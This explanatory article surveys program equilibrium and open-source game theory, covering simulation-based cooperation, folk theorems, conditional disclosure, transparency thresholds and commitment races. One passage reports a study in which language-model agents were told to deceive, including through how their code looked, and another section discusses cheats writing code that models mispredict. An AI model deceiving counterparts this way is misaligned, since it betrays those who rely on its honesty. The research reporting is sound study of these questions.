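A program could also find out what the other will do by running it. But if two programs each simulated the other to copy its action, the simulations would never end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by having the program cooperate without simulating with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its action. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further, and each program above it copies that action, so both cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

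The probability *ε* can't be too large, or a cheat could profit from the unconditional cooperation. With the payoffs used here, a company that always defects against this program earns 5 with probability *ε* and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4*ε* on average. That is less than 3 as long as *ε* is below one half.

Occasional cheating is harder to deter. Suppose the company's program defects with a small probability *d*. It gains 2 whenever it defects against a cooperator. But the other program's simulation is a separate random draw, which turns up a defection with probability (1 − *ε*)*d*. The other program then defects, which usually costs the cheat 3. Worked out in full, the cheat's average payoff is

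3 − (1 − 3*ε*)*d* − (1 − *ε*)*d*².

The other program's expected payoff never exceeds 3 if *ε* is at most one third. If *ε* were 0.4, a program that defected one time in six would earn about 3.02, so cooperation would no longer be stable. The limit on *ε* depends on the payoffs. In Oesterheld's 2022 note, a lone defector earns 4 instead of 5, so *ε* can be as high as two thirds.

A very small *ε* is safe but slow, because two of these programs run about 1/*ε* simulations before one of them stops, or about a hundred at *ε* = 0.01.

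Oesterheld showed that the two repairs, FairBot and the simulating program, also cooperate with each other, so companies don't have to agree on a method in advance. PrudentBot cooperates with both if it tolerates a small chance that the other program cooperates with a defector. The copy-checker cooperates with none of the three.

Simulation is harder to use in groups of three or more agents. If two agents each simulate a third with their own random numbers, one may see it cheat while the other sees it cooperate, so they can't coordinate a punishment. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) proves that programs that simulate each other can support the full range of program equilibria if they share a source of random numbers, but not without one.

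### Many stable deals, some of them unfair

In game theory, a folk theorem describes which payoffs are possible in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved one for programs, and Adam Kalai and colleagues proved another in 2010 for conditional commitments more generally, such as those in legal contracts. Roughly, any outcome can be stable if each side gets at least what it could secure while the other side punished it as harshly as possible.

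In the forecast game, each company can secure 1 by defecting, so any outcome that gives both at least 1 can be stable, including lopsided ones. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a deal in which one company always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first company earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. The second company's program always defects unless the first accepts these terms. The first accepts because it would earn only 1 by refusing. The second company could reduce its cooperation to one third of the time, at which point the first would earn 1 whether it accepted or refused.

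Oesterheld told Filan that he has "very mixed feelings" about such theorems because they allow so many bad outcomes, though game theorists often regard them as good news. The theorems also leave open which deal the companies choose. Reading each other's code can hold the agents to a deal, but if one company's program requires equal terms and the other's requires 60%, both programs defect.

### Revealing values only if the other side does

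So far each company has known the other's payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, extends these ideas to agents with private information. Each agent can commit to reveal what it knows if the other reveals its own information.

This could help the buyer and the foundry divide their hours on the test rig and in the machine shop. An even split is worth 150 to each and the best deal is worth 200 to each, but if one agent honestly declares its weights first, the other can use them to tailor a lie. Suppose each agent runs a program with the rule "if the other program will reveal its weights to this one, reveal mine and take the best joint deal; otherwise reveal nothing and split the hours evenly". An agent then gets 150 if it withholds its weights and 200 if it reveals them, so both reveal them. The two rules refer to each other,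 so the programs need something like Löb's theorem or the random element to avoid an endless loop.

The scheme works only if the revealed weights are true. A buyer's agent that could reveal false ones would still gain 16.7 by lying. DiGiovanni and Clifton showed that when agents can disclose information credibly, conditional disclosure can lead to efficient deals without a mediator. This doesn't contradict the limit Myerson and Satterthwaite proved for bargaining, which applies to information that nobody can verify. An audited cost figure might be verifiable, but a company's preference for speed over confidentiality probably wouldn't be.

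### Language models are hard to read

An agent built on a language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, a prompt and the software around the model, so another agent cannot read it as a list of rules. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* warns that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

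Running the other agent is more realistic. If the foundry's agent uses a publicly available model and the foundry shows its prompt, the buyer can run a copy and see how it responds. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests another substitute for proof, in which language models act as approximate interpreters of each other's policies. Both methods can give wrong results, and both depend on the foundry showing the prompt it actually uses.

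*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves what happens without this assumption. If each player can make its program do anything without changing what the other player observes, and players don't randomise over programs, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, in which nobody shows code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. A foundry that can edit its prompt after showing it is in this position unless an attestation ties the running program to the one it showed. Testing the agent from outside leaves a similar gap, because the foundry can change how the agent behaves on any request the buyer didn't test.

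Programs can cooperate even when they are only partly transparent to each other. Duclaux and colleagues had eight simple programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma with incomplete information about each other. They measured transparency as the fraction, from 0 to 1, of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would be willing to cooperate with. The table gives the results for information about the programs' behavior.

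| Confidence a program needs before it cooperates | Transparency at which full cooperation becomes stable |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.48 |
| 100% | 1 |

At the 80% level, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. The exact thresholds depend on these eight programs, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between such simple programs and language models. But the last row implies that a foundry gains nothing by being partly open if a cautious buyer insists on certainty.

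### Language models that write readable programs

A model can avoid the problem of unreadable weights by writing a short program that acts in its place. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models can read and write such programs.

For the reading test, the researchers collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that people had written in Python. A model had to predict from the code alone whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies and 84.2% when they scrambled every name in the code. The models were less accurate on strategies that involved chance.

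That accuracy would be enough to support cooperation in the forecast game. Suppose a company's program uses a model to predict the other program's move, then plays that same move, and the prediction is right with probability *r*. A program that cooperates with it earns 3*r* on average, and one that defects earns 5(1 − *r*) + *r*, or 5 − 4*r*. Cooperating is better when *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 88%, cooperating earns 2.64 and defecting earns 1.48. But nobody wrote those 239 strategies to deceive a language model, and a company that wanted to cheat would look for code whose behavior the model predicts incorrectly.

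Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and a grid game in which players collected coins and could take those that belonged to their opponent. Some agents were told only to maximise their own score. A second group had to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third could deceive where it helped, including through how their code looked. After each match the agents saw the other side's code and wrote new programs, ten times in all.

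Every kind of agent generally did best against cooperative agents, but exploited them only moderately. Cooperative agents often wrote defences against tricks they had seen in their opponents' code. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often but didn't substantially outscore their opponents. The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents could be stable. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their score took over.

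These results are weaker evidence for program equilibrium than they first appear, because players met for ten rounds in each match and a program could punish a defection without reading any code. The agents seem to have adapted to this. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat. A one-shot game would better test whether models can cooperate because of the code they read.

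Short programs suit decisions such as which forecast to send or what price to accept. They are less useful for protecting the buyer's cost data. The foundry could show a program that reads the cost sheet, computes a quote and erases the file, but the buyer would learn nothing about what the foundry's employees do with a copy. An agent that has to handle unexpected requests also can't describe all its behavior in a short program, which is one reason Edelman and colleagues proposed that agents commit to values instead of exchanging source code.

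### When openness is a weakness

When only one company shows its program, this can hurt the company if the program is flexible and help it if the program is stubborn. Suppose a pump housing costs the foundry $40 to make and is worth $60 to the buyer. If the foundry reads the buyer's program and finds that it accepts any price up to $60, the foundry will charge $60. But if the program rejects everything above $41, the foundry does best to sell at $41.

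A company can limit the danger by showing only the part of its program that handles the decision, and only to a counterpart that does the same. It can also show nothing, as in the model by Kalai and colleagues, where each owner chooses whether to make its program readable. Oesterheld notes that trading firms have good reason to keep their programs secret, because one firm's gain is usually another's loss.

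The advantage of stubbornness also creates a commitment race, in which each company wants to be first to show a program that won't compromise, so that the other has to adapt. If the buyer's program rejects any price above $45 and the foundry's program rejects any price below $55, they lose a deal worth $20 per housing. The race also encourages companies to commit before they have learned much about each other, when they are most likely to make demands the other side can't accept.

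One remedy is to refuse unfair offers only as often as necessary. Suppose the buyer considers $50 fair, which gives the foundry a profit of $10. Its program accepts any price up to $50 and accepts a higher price *P* with a probability just below 10/(*P* − 40). If the foundry asks for $55, it would make $15 on a sale, but the buyer accepts slightly less than two thirds of the time, so the expected profit is just under $10. The foundry therefore has no reason to ask for more than $50. If it honestly believes that $52 is fair and asks for that, the two still reach a deal about 83% of the time. Oesterheld, talking to Filan, suggests a similar policy of staying somewhat cooperative but punishing a biased demand enough to make it unprofitable. This deters the foundry only if it expects such a response before it commits, because a foundry that has already fixed its price without looking at the buyer's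 program won't change it.

### Programs that surprise their owners

Even complete openness doesn't guarantee that the owners can predict what their programs will do. Critch and colleagues describe several surprises, the best known being the two self-fulfilling predictions, and suspect that organisations can behave similarly. Two institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other might start to defect once they reveal their workings. Critch and colleagues therefore advise an institution that expects to do this to first adopt the stricter rule of cooperating only once it knows that the other side will.

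Critch and colleagues left open what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove cooperation meets one that cooperates unless it can prove defection. Duclaux and colleagues showed that in their proof system, the strict program defects and the lenient one cooperates, so the lenient one's owner gets the worst payoff. They also refuted the answer to an example that Critch and colleagues had marked as easy. Some other pairings remain unresolved because they depend on an open question about how long certain proofs must be.

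Computer-checked proofs are one way to avoid such surprises. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code in about two months. Two companies could refuse to let their programs interact until a proof checker had confirmed the outcome. For now, this is possible only for programs far simpler than the models that wrote the proofs.
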